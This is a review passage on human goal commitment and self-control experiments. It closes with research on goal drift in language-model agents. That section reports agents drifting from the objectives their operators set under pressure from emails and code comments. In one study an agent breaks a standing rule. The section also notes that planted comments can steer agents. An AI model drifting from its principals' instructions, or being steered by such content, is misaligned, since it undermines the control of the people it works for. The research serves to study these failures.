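The accidental pushes in earlier rounds gave similar results. When a push left the character equally far from both restaurants, players chose the original one in 30 of 41 rounds, while the planner chose it in 26 of 52. When a push left the original restaurant further away, players still chose it in 12 of 14 rounds, while the planner chose it in none of 10.

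Players who took more steps before revealing their destination were more likely to reach it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation produces stronger commitment. A simpler explanation is that these players had fewer steps left in which an accident could divert them.

### Closing off an option, and planning ahead

The second experiment tested whether people would give up an option when keeping it cost nothing. Barriers on the grid created a crossroad with two equally short paths. One led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The planner had no preference, but the players' choices depended on how many steps they had taken before the crossroad. The table shows how often they chose the path to a single restaurant:

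| Steps before the crossroad | Laboratory (20 people) | Online (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 34% |
| 1 | 44% | not tested |
| 2 | 65% | not tested |
| 4 | 86% | 64% |
| 6 | 80% | not tested |

After four steps, most players chose the path that removed the alternative, a preference Cheng and colleagues call "self-binding". Players who met the crossroad immediately tended to keep both options open, although this was statistically significant only online. Another 30 online players had the same barriers but slightly more distant restaurants, so both paths kept both restaurants within reach. Their choices were close to even (45% at zero steps and 48% at four), so the layout of the barriers can't explain the preference.

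The last round repeated the push from the first experiment but left the character equally far from both restaurants. The original restaurant was chosen 19 times out of 20, compared with 11 out of 20 for the planner.

The third experiment, a game like Pac-Man, tested whether people commit to their next target before reaching the current one. The grid always had two dots. When a player ate one, a new dot appeared somewhere else. If players had already planned to go to the remaining dot next, they should prefer it to the new one.

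The 20 players slightly preferred old dots, choosing them about 57% of the time when the old and new dots were equally far away. They chose an old dot that was five steps further away than the new one 17% of the time, but a new dot that was five steps further away than the old one only 4% of the time. They also set off faster toward old dots, after an average of 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for new ones. Cheng and colleagues call this effect a "temporal leap", because the player commits to a later target while still pursuing an earlier one.

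This kind of commitment may develop gradually in childhood. *The development of commitment* tested 50 Chinese children aged five and six and found that only the six-year-olds committed to partial plans. In both age groups, children who committed more also tended to control their attention by preparing in advance.

### Sticking to a choice before investing in it

People often persist with a project because they have already put time or money into it, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) tested whether people persist when they have invested nothing.

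In one experiment, researchers told 56 adults four short stories in which they could help one of two characters, such as a family of hungry kittens or a family of lost kittens. Helping one always took more work than helping the other, for example 20 clicks instead of 5. Adults who knew this before choosing took the harder task in an average of 1.1 of the 4 stories. The others chose first, then learned that their choice required the harder task and that they could switch. They kept their choice and did the harder task in an average of 2.9 of the 4 stories.

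Children aged four to six behaved similarly when the tasks were copying simple or complicated drawings. On average, they chose the harder task in 1.1 stories when they knew from the start what work it involved, and in 2.8 when they chose before finding out.

In another experiment, 41 adults always chose a character first, but in two of the four stories they then learned that this character no longer needed help. They stuck to the harder task in an average of 0.85 of these two stories, compared with 1.4 of the two in which the character still needed help. People were therefore not simply unwilling to change their answer.

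Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal is rewarding as soon as someone adopts it, because it guides what they think about and do next. They call this idea speculative, and note that people may feel especially loyal to a kitten in trouble.

The design also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that a participant may just like the lost kittens better. If she chooses first, the harder task always goes to the lost kittens, but if she sees the work from the start, it goes to them only half the time. So she will take the harder task more often when she chooses first, even if choosing has no effect on her. The characters were meant to be equally appealing, but an even split across a group can hide strong individual preferences.

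Preferences of this kind could at most double the adults' average, from 1.1 stories to about 2.3. The actual average was 2.9, which suggests that choosing mattered. But with fewer than 30 adults in each group, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem of such preferences, since the two restaurants differed only in position.

### What people notice while pursuing a goal

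People may stick with a goal because they pay less attention to its rivals. The neuroscientist Eleanor Holton and her colleagues tested this with a fishing game in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn et al., 2024). In each round, 30 adults chose between different amounts of crab, octopus and fish to add to a net. They earned money only for full nets, and a net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched had to throw away their catch.

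Switching to a different seafood was sometimes worth doing. Suppose a net holds 40 animals and already contains 20 crabs. If the current offers are 4 crabs or 10 octopuses a round and don't change, filling the net with crabs takes five more rounds, while starting again with octopuses takes only four. Because the offers in the game changed, the researchers wrote a program that simulated many possible futures and chose whichever seafood would fill the net soonest on average. People made similar choices to the program's, but they stuck with their current catch for too long, especially as the net filled up.

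In a second session, crab, octopus and fish symbols flashed on the screen for half a second before each choice, and the players had to click where each had been. Their answers had no effect on the fishing. Players were faster and more accurate for whichever seafood they were collecting, and those with the largest advantage in accuracy also tended to persist too long (correlation 0.50).

These results fit the idea of shielding, in which holding a goal reduces a person's attention to competing options or desire for them. But the longer people pursued a goal, the better they remembered where its symbol had been, while their memory for the other symbols stayed about the same. In this test, then, attention to the current goal increased without a measurable drop in attention to the alternatives.

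The fishing choices are better evidence that rival goals lose influence. People might give up on crabs because the supply of crabs collapsed or because the supply of octopuses soared. As their nets filled, people responded less to both changes, but their response to better alternatives fell more. They kept monitoring their current goal more closely than its rivals.

This resembles Kinny and Georgeff's improved bold agent, which ignored new holes but replanned if its target vanished. In their 2025 review, Holton and colleagues suggest that people may compare their progress with a threshold, such as the rate they expected. Foraging animals seem to do something similar, leaving a patch of food once it yields less than the average for the area.

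Brain scans linked persistence to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Activity there tracked how full the net was, even between choices, and did so more strongly in people who persisted more. The researchers also tested 23 patients with brain damage. The five with damage in part of this region persisted less than patients with damage elsewhere. They also filled their nets in fewer rounds than those patients and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. This suggests the region helps cause persistence, although five patients is a very small sample.

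Less persistence was an advantage in this game because most people persisted too much. Holton and colleagues' review proposes three reasons why stable goals might be useful in ordinary life:

- **They save thought.** As in Bratman's theory, someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes. A housemate can also pick up the pasta, which would be a waste if the plan kept changing.
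- **They shield against interference.** On the way home, the cook may be less likely to notice a takeaway restaurant, or to want its food. In one experiment, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a competing temptation, such as "basketball".
- **They supply motivation.** Progress toward a definite target can be rewarding in itself, as in Sidgwick's football example, so it can keep people going when the values behind a goal are too abstract to do so.

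The three functions of goals imply different patterns of persistence. If goals mainly save thought, people should persist most when there are many alternatives or when learning about them takes effort. If goals mainly shield people from temptation, people should persist most when they expect it. If goals mainly motivate, people should persist more with a goal like climbing a mountain than with one like getting lunch. The review leaves open whether people adjust their persistence in these ways.

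### Is persistence just a cost of switching?

The main objection to Cheng and colleagues' interpretation is that a player who has planned a route to one restaurant may stick to it because planning another takes mental effort. On this view, explaining the player's behavior doesn't require intention as a separate state of mind.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid switching goals partly because it takes effort to change how they represent a task. *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* describes a task in which some pairs of goals used the same rule for choosing actions. The 29 participants persisted too long with their goals, and when they switched, they preferred a goal with the same rule. This preference was stronger in people who slowed down more after changing rules. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* likewise attributes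 some of people's inflexibility to the effort of changing how they represent a problem.

A very slight reluctance to replan is enough to produce many of the grid results. When two restaurants are equally far away, it will lead players to favour the original one. This could explain why 19 out of 20 players returned to their first choice, and also the mild preference for old dots.

This explanation works less well for the 35 students who accepted a longer route. The grid in that experiment had no barriers, so replanning only meant walking toward the other restaurant. In the dot game, players took about 50 milliseconds longer to set off toward a new target, and two extra key presses almost certainly take longer than that. Effort could still matter more to people than time, but Cheng and colleagues doubt that replanning on an empty grid takes much of either.

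The preference for closing off an option is stronger evidence against the objection. A player who has chosen a restaurant can reach it equally quickly by either path from the crossroads without changing plans, so the difficulty of switching plans gives no reason to prefer the path that leads only there.

A broader explanation based on mental effort works better. Once players have chosen a restaurant, taking the path that leads only there means they no longer have to think about the other one. Players who meet the crossroad immediately can put off choosing by taking the open path, which leads to both. Cheng and colleagues object that working out which path is open also takes thought, so choosing a path at random might take less effort. The objection is reasonable, but some players may see which path is open almost at a glance.

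Even if mental effort explains all the results, the explanation still requires something like an intention. Suppose a programmer gives the planner a penalty worth three steps for changing its destination. It will then keep to its original restaurant after a push that adds two steps to its route, as most of the students did. But to apply the penalty, it has to remember which restaurant it was heading for. This memory guides its later moves and keeps its destination fixed through small changes in circumstances, which is much of what Bratman means by an intention. The effort explanation similarly depends on whether the player has already made a choice. Mental effort may therefore explain why people have intentions.

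The scores of 35 and 0 therefore make the comparison with the planner look more conclusive than it is. The planner had no memory of its destination, so it was almost certain to head for the nearer restaurant after the push. The experiment rules out the theory that people choose each step only by what is best from where they now stand, but not the theory that they maximise reward while also counting the effort of changing their minds.

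Cheng and colleagues also consider a social explanation. Committing early makes people easier to predict, which helps others cooperate with them, and people may do it out of habit even when alone. A program that guessed destinations from movements identified the players' destinations sooner than the planner's. In a follow-up study, people also persisted more when someone was watching. This suggests that people care about being predictable, but it doesn't show that they imagine an observer when nobody is there.

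Making replanning harder while keeping the extra distance the same could test the role of effort. If effort causes persistence, people should persist more on complicated maps than on empty ones. A planned follow-up to the research on shared rules is a related test in which no two goals use the same rule.

### What a game without temptation can test

Cheng and colleagues begin their paper with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. A player at the crossroad in their experiment has no reason to think that the other restaurant will become irresistible, and players don't actually eat at either one. The player has two equal desires, whereas a smoker at a party has an urge that conflicts with a goal.

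Because the task involves no temptation, it shows that people commit to a goal even when they have no weakness to guard against, and that they do so without instructions. Mistakes are also easy to measure, because the shortest route doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. When a dieter refuses cake, by contrast, an observer can't easily tell whether she kept to her goal or just wasn't hungry.

But people who keep a commitment despite a two-step detour might still give in to a craving. Players in the dot game usually abandoned the old dot when it was five steps further away, so a modest advantage outweighed most of their commitments. Holton and colleagues call the better alternatives in the fishing game "temptation", but a larger supply of octopuses only gives players a reason to switch. It doesn't distort their judgement or make them want something they would rather not want.

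The experiments on rats have the opposite limitation. They involve real hunger and real food, but the rats have no long-term plan that eating could disrupt. To test whether people stick to a goal despite an urge, researchers need participants who have both. They could, for example, ask hungry dieters to play the grid game with a real plate of food beside one of the two routes.

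## How people resist temptation: experiments, field trials and diaries

A smoker who wants to get through Friday's party without smoking can try to suppress the urge whenever someone offers her a cigarette. She can also bind herself beforehand, for example by giving a friend $200 to keep if she smokes. Or she can spend the evening with friends who don't smoke, so the urge seldom arises. Researchers have studied suppression mostly in laboratories and binding mostly in field trials. They have also asked volunteers to keep diaries to learn how often people face temptation.

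### Cookies, radishes and impossible puzzles

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked students to skip a meal, then sat them in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate-chip cookies. Some students could eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes instead. Both groups then worked on geometric puzzles that they didn't know were unsolvable. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average and the cookie eaters after about 19. A third group, who had seen no food, lasted about 21 minutes.

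Baumeister proposed that every kind of self-control uses the same limited supply of energy, so resisting the cookies left less for the puzzles. He called this depleted state ego depletion. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls that the idea came partly from reading about people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time and did badly at both.

Many later experiments used the same two-step design. One group starts with a task that requires self-control, another starts with an easier version, and everyone does the same second task. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so they can attribute a reliable difference on the second task to the first. This isolates the effect of effort, which is hard to do in ordinary life because people who resist a lot of temptations also differ in other ways. But the design doesn't show why effort matters. The radish eaters may have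 been short of willpower, or they may have been annoyed and felt they had done enough for the experimenter.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, report that their earlier analysis of the published studies found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the first task made no difference. But another team found signs that small studies had inflated the average, and their corrected estimate was close to zero. Results from small studies vary widely, so if only the impressive ones are published, the average will be too high.

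Baumeister calls it absurd to attribute hundreds of successes to luck, because luck would have produced just as many studies in which depleted people did better. This would be a good argument if journals had published results whichever way they came out. But researchers who expected depletion had little reason to write up an experiment that seemed to show the opposite, and reviewers had little reason to believe it.

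### The replications of 2016 and 2021

For *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people. They chose their methods and analysis in advance and reported the results regardless of the outcome. The ego-depletion effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

Supporters of the theory blamed the first task. In the version that Baumeister's group invented, people get used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then have to override that habit when the rules become more complicated. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that the replication used complicated rules without first building the habit. Participants may therefore have had little to override.

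Kathleen Vohs, a frequent collaborator of Baumeister's, then helped to lead a larger test that met this objection. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked specialists in depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. In all, 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures:

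- **Crossing out letters (20 laboratories).** Everyone spent seven minutes crossing out every "e". For the next eight minutes, half of them carried on as before, while the other half had to check for nearby vowels before crossing out an "e". Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, two of which were impossible.
- **Writing a story (16 laboratories).** Everyone spent five minutes writing about a recent trip, but half of them had to avoid all words containing "a" or "n". They then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

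The overall effect of depletion was 0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.14). The data were about four times more likely if depletion had no effect than if it had an effect of around 0.30, a size Vohs and colleagues had chosen in advance as plausible.

These figures leave out 30% of the participants, mostly because they made too many errors, weren't native speakers or used their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains that the journal's editor had this result moved to a supplement. But it wouldn't have rescued the theory, because an effect of 0.08 means a depleted person would do worse than a non-depleted one about 52% of the time.

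Baumeister's more serious objection is that most failed replications never depleted anyone, so they didn't test the theory. The 2021 ratings give this some support. On a seven-point scale, people rated the demanding first tasks at 4.5 for effort and difficulty, compared with 2.6 for the easy ones. But the demanding tasks left people only slightly more tired than the easy ones did (3.3 compared with 2.9). The effect also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but fatigue wasn't randomly assigned, and those people may have been less keen on the experiment for other reasons.

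Other results from the same study count against the objection. The writing task felt about 3 standard deviations more demanding than its easy version, yet it had almost no effect on the guessing questions (0.01). The letter task felt only about half a standard deviation more demanding than its easy version, but people who did it spent slightly less time on the impossible figures (0.15). If harder tasks deplete people more, the writing task should have had the larger effect. The comparison is imperfect, because the second tasks also differed and persistence may be easier to disturb than guessing.

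Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study leaves the question open. That is too generous to the original claim that exerting self-control for a few minutes causes a sizeable drop in later self-control. Two large studies looked for that drop and didn't find it.

### Depletion or fatigue

A 2025 study led by Junhua Dang made the first task much longer. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a prominent critic of the theory, reports in his blog post *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that 14 laboratories had 2,078 people spend 30 to 40 minutes on an intensely demanding task, and that the effect was moderate and hardly varied between laboratories. He calls this about as convincing as results get in psychology.

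Baumeister thinks the study by Dang and colleagues should settle the case in favour of ego depletion. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, had already described its replicability as "well established" and recommended longer and stronger tasks. Inzlicht thinks Dang and colleagues have found ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for more than a century. The theory's early supporters had insisted that depletion was different from fatigue, and that people could use up a special resource in a few minutes. By Inzlicht's count, there are over 1,000 studies of depletion, and most used short tasks that we now know are unreliable. He thinks researchers should test their claims from scratch, with about 320 people in each experiment if they use the longer task.

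Both sides cite the same evidence from daily life. Medical workers wash their hands less as a shift goes on, and doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. Baumeister attributes this to depletion and Inzlicht to fatigue. The records fit both explanations. They also don't isolate the effect of effort, since the end of a shift may be busier than the start.

Researchers still dispute whether tired people are unable to control themselves or just less willing to. Inzlicht favours the second view. Baumeister has moved some way toward it, because his experiments showed that depleted people do well when offered a good incentive, though they are even more tired afterwards. He concludes that people conserve their energy before it runs out. It is hard to see what experiment would distinguish a person saving energy from one who no longer thinks the task is worth the effort.

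*Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, which reports four preregistered studies with 686 people, also fits the idea of lower willingness. After a very demanding task, people took a test in which they had to suppress an automatic response. They became less cautious, settling on answers with less evidence, but their ability to suppress the response didn't measurably decline.

Longer effort doesn't always worsen performance. In *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025), researchers combined two demanding tasks and predicted that performance would get steadily worse, but they found no such decline. In *Attention and self-control*, Koi (2026) concludes that the evidence for a special self-control resource is hard to distinguish from the effect of fatigue on thinking in general.

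The smoker at the party therefore has little reason to fear that refusing one cigarette will leave her too weak to refuse another ten minutes later. She has more reason to worry if she arrives after a long, difficult day at work. Economists who add a mental resource to their models, as Fudenberg and Levine did, would do better to assume that it runs down over hours rather than minutes. The cake experiment they discussed is a separate matter, because the mental load came during the choice, not before it.

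### Deadlines, locked savings and cigarettes

Strotz and later economists worked out when people who expect to change their minds should limit their future choices. Experiments can test whether people do this and whether it helps.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested deadlines in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). Professionals taking a course at MIT had to write three short papers in a term. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. The 51 students in the other class chose their own, and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. A student who trusted herself would have chosen the last day of term for all three papers, since she could still hand them in early. Only 27% did. The rest gave up some freedom by choosing earlier deadlines, whose only benefit was the pressure to work.

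The class with fixed deadlines earned slightly higher grades, about 89 compared with 86. Students weren't randomly assigned to the classes, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Ariely and Wertenbroch therefore ran a second experiment, randomly assigning 60 people to different deadlines for proofreading three texts over three weeks. Those with weekly deadlines found the most errors, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. People who set their own deadlines came in between. They knew they needed deadlines but didn't set them as well as the experimenters did.

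In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. They then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 of the 710 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers had shown preference reversals were more likely to open an account, as the discounting models predict.

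After a year, savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients who received the offer than in the control group. This comparison includes the clients who turned the account down. Comparing those who accepted with those who refused could have overstated the account's effect, because those who accepted may have been keener to save anyway. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, its effect on them was about three and a half times the average among all clients who received it.

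Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman made a similar offer to smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers could pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference remained in surprise tests six months later. If the offer helped only the people who signed up, it led about a quarter of them to quit. Most of those who signed up failed the test and lost their money.

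Field trials like these can show that an offer changed what people did with their own money in everyday life, but they are less informative about how. A saver may have kept money in the account because the bank prevented withdrawals, or because having an account for a particular purpose was a reminder of that purpose.

### What it means when most people refuse

In the simplest discounting model, an agent who foresees her own lapses should welcome a free restriction that stops them. Most of the bank's clients and nearly nine in ten smokers refused. One explanation is that they were naive and expected to save or quit without help. But refusing doesn't prove naivety, because other people had reasons to refuse as well:

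- Some may not have had a conflict between their plans and their later preferences, so the restriction would have done nothing for them.
- A family with an uncertain income may need its savings in an emergency, so it has much the same reason to stay flexible as Laibson's agent, who turned down a free contract.
- A smoker with very accurate foresight may see that she would smoke despite the contract and lose her deposit.

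So the most naive and the most clear-sighted smokers may both refuse, while those in between sign.

People who lose their deposits, like the smokers who signed contracts but failed to quit, have usually overestimated either their own resolve or the force of the penalty. They foresee the temptation but underestimate its strength. Ariely and Wertenbroch's students made a milder mistake of the same kind. Because take-up alone is a poor measure of foresight, researchers could test it more directly by asking people to predict their own behavior before offering them a contract.

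### Fewer conflicts, not more victories

Experience sampling can show how often people have to resist temptation, which laboratory tasks and studies of savings accounts cannot. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults beepers to wear for a week. The beepers prompted them to report whether they were feeling a desire, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they tried to resist it, and whether they acted on it. The study collected 7,827 reports of desires.

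According to a summary in In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, people felt a desire about half of the time they were awake, and about a third of those desires conflicted with another goal. They gave in to about one in six of the conflicting desires. Most urges are therefore harmless, unlike those of Ulysses and the self-torturer.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire on trait self-control, the lasting tendency to control oneself well. One of its items is "I am good at resisting temptation." People who score high tend to do better at work, in their relationships and in their health. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence from Hofmann's diaries and later ones that people with high self-control reported fewer and weaker conflicts, but weren't clearly better at resisting a desire once they felt it.

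People can lapse much less often by having fewer conflicts, even if they are no better at resisting. Someone who gives in to temptation in one of every six conflicts will lapse twice in a week with 12 conflicts and once in a week with 6.

In *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017), Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht had 159 students report their temptations and their efforts to resist them for a week, then report their progress on personal goals at the end of the term. Students who experienced more temptation felt more depleted and made less progress. How much effort students put into resisting was unrelated to their progress. Resisting may still help, since the reports covered only a small part of the term, and one refusal the night before an exam may matter more than many on other days.

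Wenzel and colleagues pooled four sets of diaries from 559 people, with 32,049 reports in total. One set came from Milyavskaya and Inzlicht's project, so the two studies are not fully independent. People with higher trait self-control again reported weaker conflicts. They acted on conflicting desires about as much as other people (coefficient −0.03, interval −0.16 to 0.10), but acted more on desires that conflicted with nothing (0.24, interval 0.10 to 0.39).

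Wenzel and colleagues call this pattern "strategic indulgence" and compare it to an earlier finding that students with high grades went to college sports events as often as other students, but studied more on days without a game. People with high self-control were also happier, and weaker conflict accounted for more of this than strategic indulgence did (0.06 compared with 0.02). The data can't show which came first, and people who are already happy may feel less torn about what they want.

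Strategic indulgence is less well supported than weaker conflict. Wenzel and colleagues had already explored the idea in two of the four datasets before they specified their analysis. In those two, strategic indulgence had a correlation of 0.32 with trait self-control. In the other two, which were the independent test, the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant. They point out that an effect would have been harder to detect in the second pair, which contained only 6,633 reports, compared with 24,092 in the first. That may explain the result, but the idea still needs a successful test on new data.

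### Why the diaries and the experiments disagree

The 2012 diaries also produced evidence for ego depletion. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) found that people who had resisted desires often and recently were less successful at resisting later ones on the same day. The replications of 2016 and 2021 found almost no depletion effect.

One possible reason is that a day of resisting is more tiring than a few minutes of crossing out letters, which would fit the newer results with longer tasks. Another is that temptations come in clusters. A dieter at a wedding who refuses the canapés and the bread may then give in to the cake because it is more tempting, not because her earlier refusals weakened her. Researchers can give everyone the same cake in an experiment, but they can't control which temptations people meet in a diary study.

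Laboratory tasks have a different weakness. Even when a result is correct about the task, it may be a poor guide to how people act outside the laboratory. Koi notes that people's scores on tests of inhibition vary from one occasion to the next and do little to predict their self-control in daily life.

The diaries' main finding also has more than one possible explanation. Equal rates of success don't establish equal ability to resist, because a person who avoids most temptations will still meet the ones that are hardest to avoid. Suppose one smoker goes to every party, and another goes only to her sister's wedding, where everyone she loves is smoking. If both give in to half of their urges to smoke, the second may well be better at resisting, because she has faced only the hardest case.

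A second problem is that people can report only the conflicts they notice. Shaw's climber, who refocuses at the first sign of panic, might not report a conflict. Some people with high self-control may suppress urges so quickly that they hardly feel them. Wenzel and colleagues cite experiments that tracked how people moved a computer mouse when choosing between foods. People with high self-control moved the mouse less toward the tempting food and resolved the conflict sooner. This suggests that their diaries reflect weaker conflicts and not just a wish to look good. But fast, practised suppression could explain these results as well as weaker urges could.

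### Whether avoiding temptation works for everyone

The diaries don't show why people with high self-control have fewer conflicts. They may arrange their lives to avoid temptation, which others could copy, but Wenzel and colleagues measured how strong people's conflicts were, not what people had done beforehand. Earlier studies of whether high scorers choose less distracting surroundings had mixed results. High scorers may instead have better habits, or goals that shield them from competing desires. Or they may care more about being productive than about pleasure. If so, advice to avoid temptation would leave out what makes their lives easier.

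Experiments give better grounds for the advice. In Walter Mischel's studies of children who could have a larger treat if they waited, those who sang, played or even fell asleep did well at waiting, and Koi notes that teaching such tactics to other children helped them wait too. In *A Stitch in Time* (2016), Angela Duckworth and colleagues randomly assigned students to different ways of meeting their study goals over the following week. High school students who changed their surroundings, for example by putting temptations out of sight, were more likely to meet their goals than those who tried to resist temptation directly. In a second experiment, college students also did better by changing their surroundings, partly because they felt less tempted. The students reported their own success, but their methods were assigned at random, so differences in character can't explain the results.

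Some philosophers would not call this self-control. Koi describes Chandra Sripada's view that self-control means sustained effort against an impulse while it is occurring. On that definition, a child who falls asleep in front of a marshmallow exercises none, and people with high trait self-control use less self-control than everyone else. Koi thinks this is a reason to prefer a broader definition. The definition affects what researchers measure, though not which strategies work. Those who equate self-control with effort will look for it in laboratory tasks and miss most of what Duckworth's students did.

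Avoiding temptation has drawbacks that don't show up in a count of lapses. A smoker who skips a party to avoid cigarettes also loses the chance to see her friends, while a commitment contract would have allowed her to attend. Some temptations can't be avoided. A dieter can keep cake out of the house, but she still has to eat several times a day, often with people who are having food she wishes she didn't want.

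## Language-model agents on long tasks: distraction and excessive persistence

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. Developers train it to continue human writing, then reward it for good answers and finished tasks. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools, for example to run commands on a computer, and adds the results to its *context*, the text it works from. Such agents can take many steps without supervision. Some drift from the objective in their instructions, and others keep pursuing it after they should have stopped.

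### What could count as an urge or a goal

The closest thing to an urge in a language-model agent is a tendency that was strengthened by training and is triggered by something in the context. An agent that was rewarded for fixing bugs may start editing a program as soon as it reads about a bug, even if the user only asked what caused it. The closest thing to a goal is an objective that the agent uses to plan, whether it appears in the agent's instructions or is represented inside the model.

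The comparison with people is imperfect. People feel their urges, but a model can have a strong tendency without feeling anything. Shaw's idea of an activity that will end in an action unless something intervenes still applies. People have also adopted their goals, whereas an objective can be in an agent's instructions without guiding what it does, like Sheila's professed wish for a job. And because many models write out their reasoning before they act, a trained tendency can shape the reasoning as well as the action, which makes it hard to say that the tendency arises without deliberation.

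Researchers can avoid these questions by studying only behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating a complex system as if it had goals and desires when this helps predict what it will do. They make no claims about what happens inside the models.

### Drifting away from an objective

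Arike and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They gave four models the role of portfolio manager at an imaginary firm. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, set the objective as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The two objectives required different stocks.

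Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other objective, such as complaints from investors about poor returns. None told the agent to change its objective. If it drifted anyway, it received articles praising the new strategy.

The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent spent on the right stocks under pressure than without it. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit objective, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With the emissions objective, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt described the objective as "your one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other objective.

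Messages were more effective when they appealed to values that developers train into models, such as helpfulness. An email about the needs of pension funds worked better than a blunt demand for profit. The messages' effect therefore depended on the models' training as well as on the number of messages.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund met a stated condition, such as reaching a certain size, and then return to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some of which had a first phase of 64 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep stocks from the first phase than to buy more of them. The agents that drifted carried on with a means after it had served its purpose, as Sidgwick's football players may do, rather than being distracted in the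 ordinary sense.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues altered the record of the first phase. When they replaced it with one repeated word, keeping the length the same, the agents drifted little. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random strings, the agents drifted more, and the effect grew with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

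Newer models resist the original pressure almost completely. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-quarter test with the profit objective, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. They measured drift at each moment as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (R − W)/T

where R is the amount invested in the right stocks, W the amount in the wrong ones and T the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks. With 75% in the right stocks, for example, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

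The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reason before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the objective. The models that kept drifting responded to another agent's lapses somewhat as Ainslie's dieter responds to her own, which she treats as precedents.

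Some of this drift came from a misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini returned fully to the objective only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found a stronger influence from trained values. Their agents handled 12 programming requests under a standing rule, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed, it rarely broke the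 rule. Unlike the other two models, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted most clearly away from protecting privacy.

An agent that insists on a security check may serve its user better than one that obeys its instructions, so drift toward security isn't obviously a fault. But anyone who can add comments to the code can exploit this tendency by inventing a security problem.

### Reasoning one way and acting another

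Some models work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. The models played a game in which each button pays a random amount around its own hidden average. In a standard strategy, the player scores each button by its average payout so far, plus a bonus that is larger for less-tried buttons, and presses the one with the highest score.

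The largest Gemma 2 model wrote out this strategy, calculated the scores and then chose a button. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. When the calculation was correct, the model still pressed the right button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (64% according to the paper's introduction). This resembles akrasia, but the model may never have judged that it ought to press the right button, since a written calculation need not be a judgement about what to do.

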